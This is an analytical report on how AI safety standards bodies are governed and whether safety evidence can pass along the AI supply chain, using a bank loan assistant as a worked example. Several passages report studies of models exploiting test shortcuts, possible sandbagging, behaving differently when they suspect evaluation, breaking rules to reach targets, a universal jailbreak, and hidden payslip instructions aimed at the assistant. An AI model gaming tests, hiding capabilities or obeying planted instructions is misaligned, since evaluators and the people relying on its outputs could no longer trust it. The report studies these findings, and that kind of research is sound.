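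A working group could vote on a threshold, but the result would show only what its members were willing to accept. They might find it easiest to agree on a threshold that none of their current models reached. Or they could require each developer to publish its threshold and reasons before testing. That would make disagreements easier to see, but each developer would still choose its own threshold, much as it already does under California's SB 53.

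### Tests that go out of date

A test can become misleading while members are still voting on it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take a person. In OpenAI's account, METR's first results for GPT-5.4 implied a length of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of its successes. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a specification had fixed the scoring method before anyone noticed the shortcuts, testers following it would have kept reporting the higher figure.

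METR can respond to such problems quickly. When it expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it re-evaluated models so that readers could compare the results. A working group under the Alliance for OpenUSD's rules would have to repeat most of the approval process for a major revision, although the chair can shorten the process for minor updates. If Appia's members then wanted ISO and IEC to adopt their revision, they would also have to repeat the adoption process.

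The group could avoid some of this by keeping the tasks out of the specification. The specification would explain how to choose, run and score tasks, and a separate team would replace tasks that became too easy. This seems sensible, but that team would largely determine how difficult the test was, without a ballot on each change.

The model can change too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess the risks. A specification could make an attestation expire after a significant update, but its drafters would have to define "significant". OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests that a new harness might matter as much as a new model.

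### Details too dangerous to publish

A precise requirement can reveal information that helps an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past the model's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. The institute then built a harness that applied the method automatically. A good performance requirement might ask for safeguards that withstand this attack, but printing the method in a free specification would give it to everyone. Companies in the working group would see it even earlier, in the drafts.

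Ordinary test questions are less dangerous to publish, but keeping them secret still helps, as with MLCommons's hidden prompts. OpenAI also prefers private or newly written tasks where possible. A working group could publish the testing procedure and give the tasks only to testers it trusted. Anyone could then read the specification, but most companies could not run the full test themselves, and their customers would have to trust a result they could not reproduce.

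Evaluators' reports can also contain sensitive details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving developers a narrow right to remove them, while evaluators keep editorial control and explain whether the missing details affect their conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted similar terms when they gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring METR to get their approval before publishing. A specification could include these conditions, but somebody would still have to judge which details were too dangerous to publish.

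### Records of activity

Assessors may learn little about risk from the practices that are easiest to check, such as whether a developer ran a test, kept the records and had a manager sign the report. OpenChain similarly sets requirements for a company's licence compliance programme. A good programme probably prevents many breaches, and companies can usually correct the ones it misses. But a developer may be unable to correct the mistake of releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

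A demanding test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test, can still leave it unclear whether a model does it. OpenAI wants evaluators to look for sandbagging. The evaluation group Apollo created a situation in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none of the control samples. It might have behaved differently if it had not suspected a test. A developer that ran this check and reported it fully would satisfy a requirement to look for sandbagging, even if the result was inconclusive.

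*Frontier AI Auditing* also raises doubts about the construct validity of benchmarks, or whether they measure what their designers intend. Better records don't solve this problem. A developer could document every question and score in a biology exam without learning whether its model would help a novice in a laboratory.

Disclosure still has value, because outside experts can only criticise a test if they know how the developer ran it. But a reporting standard such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* would not by itself stop the release of a dangerous model. To do that, a specification would also have to tie the decision to release to the test result, which OpenAI's playbook does not propose.

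## Who decides inside a foundation-hosted standards body?

Whether Appia's members ever tie a model's release to a test result depends on who can vote on their specifications. Appia does not appear to have published its charter, so the best guide is the Alliance for OpenUSD, another JDF project, whose three membership tiers have the same names as Appia's. The Agentic AI Foundation, a second comparison, has one board for money and membership and another for technical questions.

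### What each part controls

The host foundation decides little about content. Under its charter for OpenUSD, the Joint Development Foundation (JDF) checks that the project respects JDF's non-profit status and policies, and otherwise helps only when the project asks. JDF would have no reason to object if Appia's members set a safety threshold too low. The Linux Foundation holds OpenUSD's money and has the final say over how it is spent, though it generally follows the steering committee's directions. To cover administration, it keeps 9% of the first $1 million the project receives each year and 6% of anything above that.

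The steering committee has most of the power. It admits members, sets up and dissolves working groups, directs the budget, approves finished documents and decides whether to offer them to another standards body. The working groups write the text. A new safety requirement would therefore need support first from the companies drafting it and then from the steering committee, which can reject a document but cannot simply write its own.

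Only member companies vote, while foundation staff run the mailing lists and other tools. The project charter sets the rules for membership and voting, and each working group has its own charter covering its scope, patents and copyright. OpenUSD's chair is also an employee of a member company, and automatically loses the post on leaving that company.

Appia seems to follow this pattern. According to the Appia Foundation, members write the specifications in working groups open to all members, and the steering committee will decide whether Appia develops or owns certification schemes. The foundation invites newcomers to join as general or contributing members, without mentioning the steering tier. It also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society.

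### Seats, fees and votes

A steering member of OpenUSD pays $100,000 a year and a general member pays $10,000. Both must also pay for Linux Foundation membership. General members can vote in working groups. Contributors pay nothing, but they can join only the groups the steering committee chooses for them, and they cannot vote when a group fails to reach consensus.

The founders of the Alliance for OpenUSD (Pixar, Adobe, Apple, Autodesk and NVIDIA) each keep a seat on its steering committee until they resign or the other steering members remove them for cause. Two more seats rotate among the general members, usually every three years. Only the founders vote in those elections, so paying the higher fee is not enough to get a seat. General members may comment on the candidates. Only the founders elect the chair, and they can enlarge the committee to a maximum of nine seats. The alliance formed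 in 2023 and had its first rotating members by November 2024, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alliance for OpenUSD Announces New Rotating Steering Committee Members* (2024).

Each company has one vote, however many people it sends. It shares that vote with any company it controls and any company with the same parent. Control means holding more than half of the voting stock or decision-making authority. Microsoft owns less than half of OpenAI, so the two would vote separately under this rule.

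Members try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a proposal needs votes from three-quarters of the members who have attended at least half of the last four meetings. If all seven members of the steering committee meet that requirement, a proposal needs six votes, so any two companies can block it. The five founders then need one more vote, which can come from either of the two rotating members they elected.

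The same threshold would let a minority block requirements in a working group on frontier safety. Suppose twelve companies had votes and four of them developed frontier models. If those four opposed a requirement to delay dangerous models, the other eight could not pass it. Four companies that wanted strict rules could also block a weak requirement, but a deadlock leaves no requirement, which suits a company that never wanted one. Changing the threshold would take a unanimous vote of the steering committee.

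### Patents, copyright and competition law

OpenUSD's working groups chose the patent policy of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), under which members license their essential patents free of charge. JDF's template also offers the policy shared by ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, which lets a patent owner ask for reasonable royalties, and an option that provides no patent licence. Appia does not appear to have announced its choice. If one of its members had patented a method for monitoring AI agents, the choice could determine whether a small testing laboratory had to pay to use the method.

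Members can't avoid these commitments by leaving at the last moment. When a company withdraws, its commitment still covers material that was in a draft 45 days before it left, unless the company formally excludes the patents concerned. The commitment also binds anyone who later buys those patents.

Copyright affects what critics can do with a finished specification. OpenUSD's members agree that the project owns the collective text. The Trust over IP Foundation's *Working Group Charter*, a template from another Linux Foundation project, defaults to a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone republish and adapt the text if they credit the source. If Appia used that licence, a university group that found its criteria too weak could publish a stricter version. If Appia owned the text and kept the right to adapt it, the group would need permission or would have to write its own criteria from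 scratch.

Competition law limits what members can discuss. OpenUSD's members agree not to talk about prices, distribution, dividing up markets or customers, or "any other topic that should not be discussed among competitors". Chairs remind them of their legal obligations at each meeting. Most testing methods should be legally safe to discuss. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products until they pass a test is legally riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. Cautious company lawyers might keep it off the agenda even if a court would allow it.

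### The Agentic AI Foundation's two boards

According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the foundation's governing board decides on the budget, investments, recruitment and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily work. When Anthropic handed MCP to the foundation, the maintainers responsible for its specification kept their existing structure.

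A technical committee sits between the governing board and the projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for applicants, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, and then the board's final approval, to join the foundation. The project's backers do not have to be members of the foundation.

The governing board and the technical committee have different jobs, but largely the same companies sit on both. Each of the eight Platinum members has a guaranteed seat on the governing board, and Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that each also has one representative on the technical committee. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced these members at its launch as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than 3% of the foundation's 305 members therefore have guaranteed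 seats. If five of the eight backed a project on the technical committee, the same companies would then help decide its final approval on the governing board.

Platinum membership in the Agentic AI Foundation costs $350,000 a year for a company already in the Linux Foundation, and all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat on the governing board. A Shopify executive took that seat in January 2026. The membership page lists Silver fees from $5,000 for firms with fewer than 100 employees to $75,000 for those with at least 5,000. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates, without a vote.

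The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page also refers to an "AAIF Charter", but the charter does not appear to be public. The foundation's website index lists pages for the board, technical committee and working groups, but none for a charter. The foundation is a "directed fund", a pot of money that the Linux Foundation manages for a particular purpose. LF Edge (2021), the charter of another directed fund, sets out a similar division, in which a governing board manages the fund and each technical project has its own charter. The LF Edge charter doesn't show how the Agentic AI Foundation's board votes or how members could remove a director.

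| | Appia Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation | Alliance for OpenUSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top decision-makers | Steering committee | Governing board, with a technical committee for projects | Steering committee led by five founders |
| Who writes the technical text | Working groups open to all members | Each project's maintainers and contributors | Working groups |
| Top yearly fee | Apparently not public | $350,000, plus Linux Foundation membership | $100,000, plus Linux Foundation membership |
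| Free participation | Apparently not public | Associates, without votes | Contributors, without formal votes |
| Public rules | Outline of tiers and powers; no charter or voting rules found | Fees and rules for admitting projects; no foundation charter found | Charter, fees, voting rules and drafting procedures |

The most important difference for safety standards is who gives final approval. Buying a seat on the Agentic AI Foundation's board does not give a company a vote on the text of MCP, but in a JDF project like OpenUSD, the steering committee approves the specification.

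### The American test

The US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies, in Circular A-119, to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own where practical. The circular's 2016 revision defines the process for developing such standards by its openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. Agencies may use other standards too, but they have more reason to consider those from a body that meets these criteria.

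Openness means that interested parties can participate meaningfully, without discrimination and under transparent procedures. OpenUSD is reasonably open to companies, since its charter invites any party to join and many companies can afford $10,000. It is less open to everyone else. Outsiders must sign a feedback agreement before commenting on a draft. The agreement licenses their contributions to the project and forbids them from sharing non-public drafts, normally for five years. The project need not use their comments. A patients' group that signed the agreement to comment on a medical AI test could not then show its own members what was wrong with the draft.

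The circular requires balance, meaning broad involvement with no single interest dominating decisions. Giving each company one vote helps. The Alliance for OpenUSD's procedures also bar any company from holding more than half of the chair posts, although the steering committee can make exceptions for people with rare expertise. The founders must also consider geography and industry when they fill rotating seats. These rules protect companies from each other, but they would not protect the public if all the companies shared an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet. Appia's thirteen initial members come from many industries, which is an advantage, but all of them are companies.

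OpenUSD meets most of the requirements for due process, which include published procedures, adequate notice and enough time to review drafts. It circulates agendas three business days before meetings. Working groups record the comments they reject and send them to the steering committee with the draft, so a minority's objection to a safety test would at least reach the people approving it. Appia may well have similar rules, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot check.

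The circular asks for impartial handling of procedural appeals, and OpenUSD provides it within narrow limits. A member directly harmed by a procedural decision has 45 days to appeal. If informal discussion fails, three steering committee members without a conflict of interest hear the case, give each side at least 45 minutes and issue a final decision. The process can take about four months. Members cannot appeal on the grounds that a test is technically bad, only that the group failed to consider the problem fairly. Non-members cannot appeal. The weakest part of the arrangement is that appeals against the steering committee's own decisions go back to the chair and the same committee.

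Consensus is the easiest criterion for this model to meet. The circular defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, and a three-quarters vote after an attempt to settle objections is stricter than a simple majority.

### The World Trade Organization's principles

A committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted six principles for international standards in 2000. They matter because, under WTO rules, governments should generally base technical regulations on relevant international standards. If a country rejected an Appia specification and wrote a conflicting rule, whether the specification counts as an international standard could become an issue in a trade dispute.

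Under the first principle, transparency, a body should announce its work early, make drafts available and take account of written comments. OpenUSD falls short of this. Its charter calls discussions and drafts "not confidential", but members may not disclose them publicly without approval, and nobody may record meetings. Appia promises free access to its finished specifications. To publish drafts too, it would need either a separate decision by its members or a charter that already allowed it.

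Under the WTO's definition, a standards body is open if the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members have access to it. ISO approaches this through national standards bodies. A foundation of companies gives countries no seats, even if it lets companies from anywhere join. The WTO's principle of impartiality and consensus raises the same doubts as the American test, because OpenUSD's founders hold privileges that later members cannot earn.

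Nobody can yet judge Appia on effectiveness and relevance (whether its standards meet regulatory and market needs and keep up with technology). Appia looks strong on coherence (avoiding overlap with other international bodies) because its members plan to build on ISO and IEC standards.

The last principle, the development dimension, is that bodies should make it practical for developing countries to take part. OpenUSD charges a start-up in Nairobi the same fee as one in California. The Agentic AI Foundation's free associate membership and its fees for small firms are somewhat better, but members must still pay for the staff time that regular meetings require. Adoption by ISO and IEC would give national bodies a vote, but only on a finished text.

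### Do members pay for influence?

The day after the Agentic AI Foundation's launch, participants on a W3C mailing list were arguing about its fees. Melvin Carvalho wrote that they looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, and that the money mostly pays for administrators and managers. Cornejo is probably right about where much of the money goes. But an organisation can charge fees to cover staff without reserving board seats for those who pay most. It can also charge much less for a seat. When the Trust over IP Foundation launched, its *Organization Structure* set steering membership at $20,000 a year for larger organisations and $5,000 for those with fewer than 100 employees, and let individuals contribute free.

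Until January 2016, the Linux Foundation's individual members, who paid $99 a year, could elect two directors to a board that corporate members dominated. The foundation then changed its bylaws to remove that right. In a blog post, *Linux Foundation quietly drops community representation*, the Linux developer Matthew Garrett connected the timing to Karen Sandler's plan to stand for election. Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, which was supporting a lawsuit against VMware, a corporate member, over Linux's licence. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, replied that the two existing community directors were staying and that the new way of choosing them matched practice at comparable organisations.

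The episode shows that outsiders' representation is fragile if a board they don't control can abolish it, although the timing does not prove that the board wanted to keep Sandler out. It also illustrates the difference between elected and appointed representatives, since a board is unlikely to appoint someone who supports a lawsuit against one of its members.

Defenders can point to the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups, which are open to every membership level and can shape a proposal long before a vote. In early 2026 only Platinum and Gold members chaired them, but the foundation now lists eligibility to chair as a Silver member benefit. Getting involved has been harder than the rules suggest, and the foundation acknowledged in *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026) that for many members the route to contributing had "stayed foggy". The groups also send their proposals to the governing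 board and technical committee, where the Platinum companies sit.

Working in public is a better answer to the complaint, because people can follow the work without joining. Nalley notes that the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch. A researcher who saw five companies reject a security project could at least report their reasons. JDF also offers a "Community Specification" procedure, in which members draft in a shared repository of the kind programmers use for code. If Appia used this procedure and made the repository public, critics could examine each change before a vote.

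Free associate seats mainly provide access and recognition. They could help a university researcher meet the engineers who maintain a protocol, which may well be worth more than a vote on the budget. But associates cannot stop a decision, and a foundation that counts them in its membership total can look more representative than its board is.

Before the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, there was concern that NVIDIA, which had started it, dominated it. A new host can take over the name, the money and the legal rights, but the company that supplies most of the engineers and early drafts may still lead the work. In OpenUSD, which NVIDIA co-founded, the company has one vote. It cannot pass or block a decision alone when all seven steering members are eligible to vote, but it helps choose every rotating member. Whether the move dilutes NVIDIA's influence in the alliance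 to a similar degree depends on how the alliance allocates seats and who does the technical work.

### What an advisory board can change

Appia's planned advisory board would bring in the groups missing from its membership, but the foundation has not said the board would have a vote. The board could still improve a specification. A biologist might notice that a test for dangerous knowledge omits the hardest laboratory step, and engineers would probably welcome the correction. Advice is likely to work less well when the members understand the problem but don't want to pay for the solution. If the board recommended independent testing before every major release, the steering committee could approve self-assessment instead.

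A vote would only partly solve this. PQCA's *TAC Charter* reserves one seat for an academic or research nominee on the technical committee of PQCA, a Linux Foundation cryptography alliance. That person cannot outvote the companies, but takes part in the discussion from the start and can raise objections before members settle on their positions.

Appia's advisers could gain more power from publicity than from one vote. They would need to see drafts early and publish their advice without the steering committee's permission, and the committee would have to answer them in writing. Advisers who thought a test was too weak could then warn regulators and buyers before anyone relied on it. OpenUSD's restriction on disclosure would prevent much of this if Appia copied it.

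## Can safety evidence be passed along the supply chain?

Most companies in the AI supply chain will never run a frontier safety test. A bank that buys an AI product cannot inspect the underlying model and probably employs nobody who could judge it. Whatever Appia's steering committee approves will therefore reach the bank mainly through evidence pass-through. The Appia Foundation explains this as allowing a company to rely on what its supplier has already demonstrated about the parts the supplier controls, without demonstrating it again. The company remains accountable for its own use of the product.

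The Linux Foundation promises "seamless reuse" of safety evidence. This is plausible for facts that stay the same when a component is passed on, such as who made it, but less so for a model's behaviour, which can change with the instructions, data and tools that the next company adds.

### A bank's loan assistant

Suppose a bank buys an assistant that reads loan applications, summarises them and advises staff on whether to lend. An integrator built the assistant on a developer's model, which runs on a cloud host's computers.

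| Company | What it can show | What the next company may rely on | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How a named version of the model did in tests of bias, accuracy and resistance to hidden instructions | Those results, for that version and those test conditions | The model with the integrator's instructions, data and tools |
| Cloud host | That it keeps customers' data separate and runs the version the integrator ordered | The security of the service and, if the host can prove it, the identity of the model | The quality of the model's answers |
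| Integrator | How the finished assistant handled sample applications, and that it cannot approve a loan by itself | The results for the standard product with its standard settings | The assistant with the bank's applicants, lending rules and staff |

An applicant could upload a payslip containing instructions, invisible to staff, for the model to recommend approval. The developer can test how the model handles hidden instructions in general, but only the integrator knows how its software extracts text from a payslip.

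The bank must still test whether the assistant applies its lending rules correctly and treats comparable applicants alike. It must also test whether loan officers notice bad recommendations or simply accept them, which no supplier can do for it. The UK's testing framework for public bodies similarly recommends checking whether people can override the system and whether non-technical users can spot its errors, according to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of what governments expect from users of AI. The framework gives more than 80% acceptable outputs as an example of a threshold, though a bank would presumably want a much stricter one.

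Much frontier safety evidence would be irrelevant to this bank. For example, a developer's evidence that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon has no bearing on loans. The bank has more use for evidence that the model resists manipulation and stays within its permissions, which is also relevant to severe risks.

### What reuse saves

Suppose the assistant has five components: the model, the hosting service, a content filter, a document reader and the integrator's loan software. If 40 banks use the same five components and each bank assesses everything itself, they need 200 component assessments and 40 assessments of complete systems. If the banks share the component assessments, they need only 5 of those and the same 40 system assessments, so the total falls from 240 to 45.

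At invented prices of $20,000 for a component assessment and $50,000 for a system assessment, reuse cuts the total cost from $6 million to $2.1 million and saves each bank $97,500. Even if each bank had to spend an extra $50,000 testing how the components worked together, it would still save $47,500. Pass-through can therefore be worthwhile even if much of the evidence needs checking again after integration.

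Reuse removes duplicate checks that might have caught a mistake. If one assessor has a 10% chance of noticing a subtle flaw in the model, 40 assessors working independently have a 98.5% chance that at least one of them will. In practice, assessors use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, so the actual loss is smaller. But if the shared assessment is wrong, all 40 banks would rely on the same mistaken certificate. A second assessment of each shared component would cost $100,000 in this example, or $2,500 per bank, which looks like good value.

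### Four claims at 95%

Suppose the bank's case for using the assistant depends on four claims: the model treats comparable applicants alike, the host runs the version that the developer tested, the integrator's software stays within its permissions, and the bank's staff catch serious errors. If each claim is 95% likely to hold and the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. To be 95% sure of all four, the bank would need each to be about 98.7% likely.

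Whether the claims fail independently makes less difference than one might expect. The chance that all four held would be 95% if they always failed together and 80% if no two ever failed together.

None of these figures includes failures caused by the combination itself. For example, the document reader might drop details about irregular income when it shortens long applications, and the model might then mark down self-employed applicants, even if both components had passed their own tests. If such a problem had a 10% chance of arising even when all four claims held, the 81% would fall to about 73%. The suppliers' certificates don't provide enough information to work out that 10%, so someone has to test the combination.

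### Fine-tuning

An integrator might fine-tune the developer's model, which means training it further on the integrator's own examples, such as past lending decisions. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's safeguards. They trained two small open models on ordinary questions and answers, saving 150 versions during training. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled.

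Fine-tuning on these ordinary answers made the models substantially more harmful in every case. After four passes through the same data, one model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the random seed used in training, so two integrators could follow the same procedure and get models that differ in safety. When the researchers instead trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its safety. This suggests that most of the loss comes from unfamiliar content, which for most models would include a bank's lending records.

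These models had one billion and seven billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so the effect might be smaller for the model in the loan assistant. Studies of medical fine-tuning suggest that the effect also varies widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions that others had fine-tuned for medicine. On a measure of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions, the original scored 1.6, UltraMedical scored 61.2 and another medical version scored 4.8.

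Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for a care robot and found that an UltraMedical model became consistently safer. Three other medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe. The two studies used different tests and perhaps different versions of UltraMedical, so both may well be right. An integrator should therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a new product that needs its own conformity assessment, and the certificate should name the use that the assessor tested.

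Integrators often fine-tune a model by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and they can combine several. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that after adapters are merged, the assumptions under which evaluators approved each one may no longer hold. In that case, separate certificates for two adapters would not cover the two combined.

### Tools and agent software

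The integrator will probably keep the model's weights unchanged and build agent software around it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much this changes safety scores by testing six leading models, each alone and inside three kinds of agent software. The tests produced 60,112 scored responses and covered bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

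The averages are fairly encouraging for pass-through. Scores stayed within two percentage points of the model's score alone with two kinds of agent software, one in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and one that uses several agents. Scores fell by 7.3 points with the third kind, map-reduce, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers. Part of that drop occurred because the split often removed the multiple-choice options from the question, which in effect gave the workers a different test.

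But a bank buys one model, and results for individual models differed greatly from the average. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration. Even without agent software, models scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy when they answered freely instead of choosing from a list. A loan assistant writes its own summaries, so the developer's multiple-choice results may be a poor guide to them.

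Tools can make a model more dangerous simply by enabling it to complete tasks. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office work in simulated workspaces. Without added help, the models completed at most 8% of the tasks, and many runs ended within three steps. With an extra prompt and "skills" (packaged instructions for using the tools), they completed 39% to 63%. The skills also increased unsafe actions, but the extra prompt counteracted the increase. With both, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took unsafe actions in 7% of the safety tests and Anthropic's Opus in 23%, although Opus completed more of the work.

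A developer that tested only the bare model might have recorded few unsafe actions because the model hardly acted. The protective prompt is also easy to undo. If the integrator supplied one with the loan assistant and the bank rewrote it to make the tone friendlier, the integrator's safety results might no longer apply.

### Updates

A supplier can also change the model after everyone has finished testing. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent can break a rule to reach a target. Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, so a bank that moves to a newer model cannot assume it is safer. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

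An overall score can hide a change that matters to a particular customer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight model releases with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, some using text alone and others combining text with images. Between releases, the prompts' success rate against GPT models fell by 4% with text alone and rose by 18% with images. The success rate rose overall for Claude models, which remained the least harmful, and fell for the Pixtral and Qwen families. If the loan assistant reads photographs of payslips, its integrator needs the image results.

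A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. For *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same request for database code on two consecutive days. The first day's code passed all their tests, but the second day's failed a test for safe data handling. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but this was a small manual check, and a model can give different answers to the same request by chance.

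Customers usually cannot check whether the model they are using is the one described in its safety report. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none published information that would let an outsider confirm this. Only Anthropic's report named the exact version tested. DeepSeek kept the product name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months, so an integrator that ordered it could have passed on evidence about a model that the service no longer ran. The host also matters. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that are absent when a customer buys the same model directly from OpenAI.

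Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, and a large bank might negotiate access to more. But six of the nine providers had contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so some customers may hesitate even to run their own checks.

Repeating every test after every change would cancel the savings from reuse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the response to the change: full re-evaluation for a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documents for measurable drift in behaviour, and logging and disclosure by the provider for a new filter, system prompt or tool. This is sensible for the developer, but the bank might need a stricter rule, because a new filter that blocked discussion of debt would be serious for a lender even if it were minor for most customers.

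### Models that suspect a test

Tests are weaker evidence if the model recognises them. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warns that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected.

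A model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would, so 96% is not the share of results that are wrong. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring how suspicion affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

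Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version. A bank relying on an openly labelled test of Fable 5.2 might therefore expect far less cheating than it would get.

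OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite problem in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied made worse safety decisions in tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

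An assessor can adjust for a test that always makes models look safer than they are, but not for a bias of unknown size and direction. When the result is passed along the supply chain, the error reaches every customer that relies on it.

The bank can avoid part of this problem by testing the assistant on real work. A standard fairness test presents two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and a capable model might recognise the pattern. Instead, the bank could let the assistant process genuine applications for a few months while staff make every decision without seeing its recommendations, then compare the two. This is slow, and past staff decisions may be biased too, but the model would be much less likely to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial auditing and monitoring during training and deployment.

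Waiting to see what happens in real use is much less acceptable for severe risks. For example, a developer can't let customers attempt a biological attack to find out whether its laboratory test was realistic.

### Signatures, component lists and hardware records

Several technologies can help link safety evidence to the right component. The simplest is model signing. The developer calculates a hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and signs it with a secret key. A customer who downloads the model can recalculate the hash and check the signature. A match proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly those files. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, and it doesn't prove that the developer tested these files unless the test report contains the same hash.

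Signatures are less useful to the many integrators that access a model over the internet, because they never receive its files. The hosting company Replicate partly solves this by identifying each deployed version with a hash. Abraham and Bucknall point out that an evaluator can record the hash and later check that the service is running the same version. This check depends on Replicate reporting the hash truthfully. Other hosts could offer something similar.

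SPDX, the format for component lists that became an ISO standard, now has an AI profile with fields for a model's training, known limitations and safety risk. If researchers discovered a flaw in a widely used model, a bank with such a list for its loan assistant could quickly check whether the assistant was affected. But the list is only a statement by the supplier, who can describe the risk as low without having tested anything. A signature on the list proves who made the statement and that it hasn't been altered since.

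TRACE, the hardware-attested specification that the Linux Foundation accepted from the security company OPAQUE this August, covers what happens while the system runs. According to the Linux Foundation, a TRACE record binds together the runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tool use, and stays with the workload when it moves between clouds. The specification builds on existing standards, including SLSA.

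For the loan assistant, such a record could prove that the host ran the approved software under a policy that kept medical records out of lending decisions. That is much stronger than a promise from the host, provided the processor's secret keys are safe and the record covers the whole system. But an assistant could follow the policy and still underrate applicants from one neighbourhood. In that case, TRACE would help an investigator identify which system made the mistake.

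The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists security controls and assigns responsibility for them to roles such as cloud provider, model provider, application provider and customer. If the developer assumes that the integrator screens uploaded payslips for hidden instructions, while the integrator assumes that the model ignores them, going through the matrix together should reveal the gap. A completed matrix shows only which controls each company says it operates. An independent audit can confirm that the controls exist, but the bank would still need tests to learn how often a hidden instruction gets through.

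Together, these tools could solve the identity problem fairly well. The test report would give the model's hash, the signature would tie it to the developer, and a hardware record would confirm that the host was running the same files. The bank would then know that the evidence was about the model it was using. Customers of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* could not verify this from public information.

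### How auditors rely on suppliers in cloud computing

Cloud companies faced a similar problem years ago. Thousands of customers wanted to know whether a provider protected their data, and the provider could not let each of them send auditors into its buildings. Instead, a provider hires an independent auditor to write one report for all its customers. In the United States, this is usually a SOC 2 report, which follows rules from the country's professional body for accountants.

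A Type 1 report covers whether the provider had suitable controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the failures. Customers generally learn more from a Type 2 report because staff may not follow even a well-designed rule when they are busy. Most AI safety reports are like Type 1 reports in that they describe tests from around the time of release and give little evidence about the months that follow.

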